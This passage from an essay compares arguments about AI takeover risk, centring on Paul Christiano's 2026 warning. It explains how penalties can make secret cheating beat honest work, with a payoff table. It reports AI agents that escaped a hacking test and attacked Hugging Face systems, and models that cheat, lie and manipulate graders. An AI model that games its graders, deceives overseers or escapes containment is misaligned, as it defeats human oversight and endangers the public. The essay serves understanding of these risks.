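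Heylighen is more persuasive when he argues that AI lacks the human drive to compete for status and territory. People have that drive because of their ancestry. An AI doesn't share that ancestry, so it won't automatically inherit human greed or cruelty any more than it will inherit human sympathy. Pessimists answer that an AI wouldn't need a lust for power to seek it, since power is useful for almost any goal. Heylighen does see a danger in AI that can copy itself. The versions that spread best would multiply, whatever their users wanted, and could end up competing with people for electricity.

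### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months earlier, gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual AI safety series in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens in the world, with nobody able to stop them.

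His reason has little to do with evolution. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises it as a problem with training, which produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

An invented example shows how a penalty can do this. A model gets 1 point for passing a task, 0 for failing and −1 if the grader catches it cheating. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes unless the grader catches it.

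| What the model does | Average score if nobody checks | Average score if the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats openly, and a check catches it 80% of the time | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Cheats secretly, and a check catches it 10% of the time | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The penalty stops open cheating but makes secret cheating a better strategy than honesty unless the grader catches more than 30% of it. Catching it gets harder as models become more capable than the people or programs that check them. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that training on human feedback, which he helped develop, will probably stop working at some point.

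Christiano's main example is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the agents escaped onto the internet and affected the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes the agents' behavior as cheating to get a good grade. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

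This warning doesn't depend on the representation claim, because a model that understands its graders well can fool them more easily. It doesn't depend on the motivation claim either, since students have all the human quirks and some still cheat in exams. A model without human sympathy might cheat more readily, but Christiano's argument would still hold if the model had some, as long as training kept rewarding undetected cheating. Even the goal of getting a high score is human-like in Carlsmith's sense.

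Christiano's argument also shows a limit of Carlsmith's comparison with recognising cats. Carlsmith explicitly assumed that the training examples have accurate labels and that the AI isn't deliberately misleading its testers. Christiano expects both assumptions to fail.

The evidence for Christiano's mechanism is better than the evidence for his timing. Developers have repeatedly caught models cheating, but nobody has seen one move from cheating on a test to trying to seize lasting control. Christiano said that he had no mathematical model and that any number he gave would be a personal opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he expects the real chance to be much lower because he thinks they won't. According to Infobae, he had estimated in September a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within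 three. It is reasonable to call a 15% chance of catastrophe high.

The table lists what each writer's argument relies on and how strong a version the writer defends.

| Author | What the argument relies on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The motivation claim, and the premise that developers can't yet give an AI the goals they choose | Caring is unlikely to arise by default and very hard to produce on purpose, but not impossible. They are nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence soon. |
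| Byrnes | The motivation claim, for AI that learns mainly from rewards | He expects ruthlessness by default, but thinks developers might design something better. |
| Turner | Rejecting the motivation claim, because developers could copy how people learn to care without repeating evolution | He has only parts of an explanation of how people learn to care. |
| Wentworth | Rejecting the representation claim, because most human concepts have a fairly short translation into an AI's | He is about 80–90% confident. |
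| Barnett | Rejecting the representation claim, for ordinary human judgement | He is confident about what models know and uncertain how hard it is to shape their motives. |
| Heylighen | Rejecting both claims, because language models learn knowledge and values together | He puts the chance that a language model would propose the paperclip disaster at zero. |
| Carlsmith | Neither claim, because an AI with strange motives might still refuse to go rogue | He is hopeful about AI of intermediate ability and very worried about superintelligence. |
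| Christiano | Neither claim, because training rewards cheating that nobody catches | He sees a high risk within three years, as a personal judgement. |
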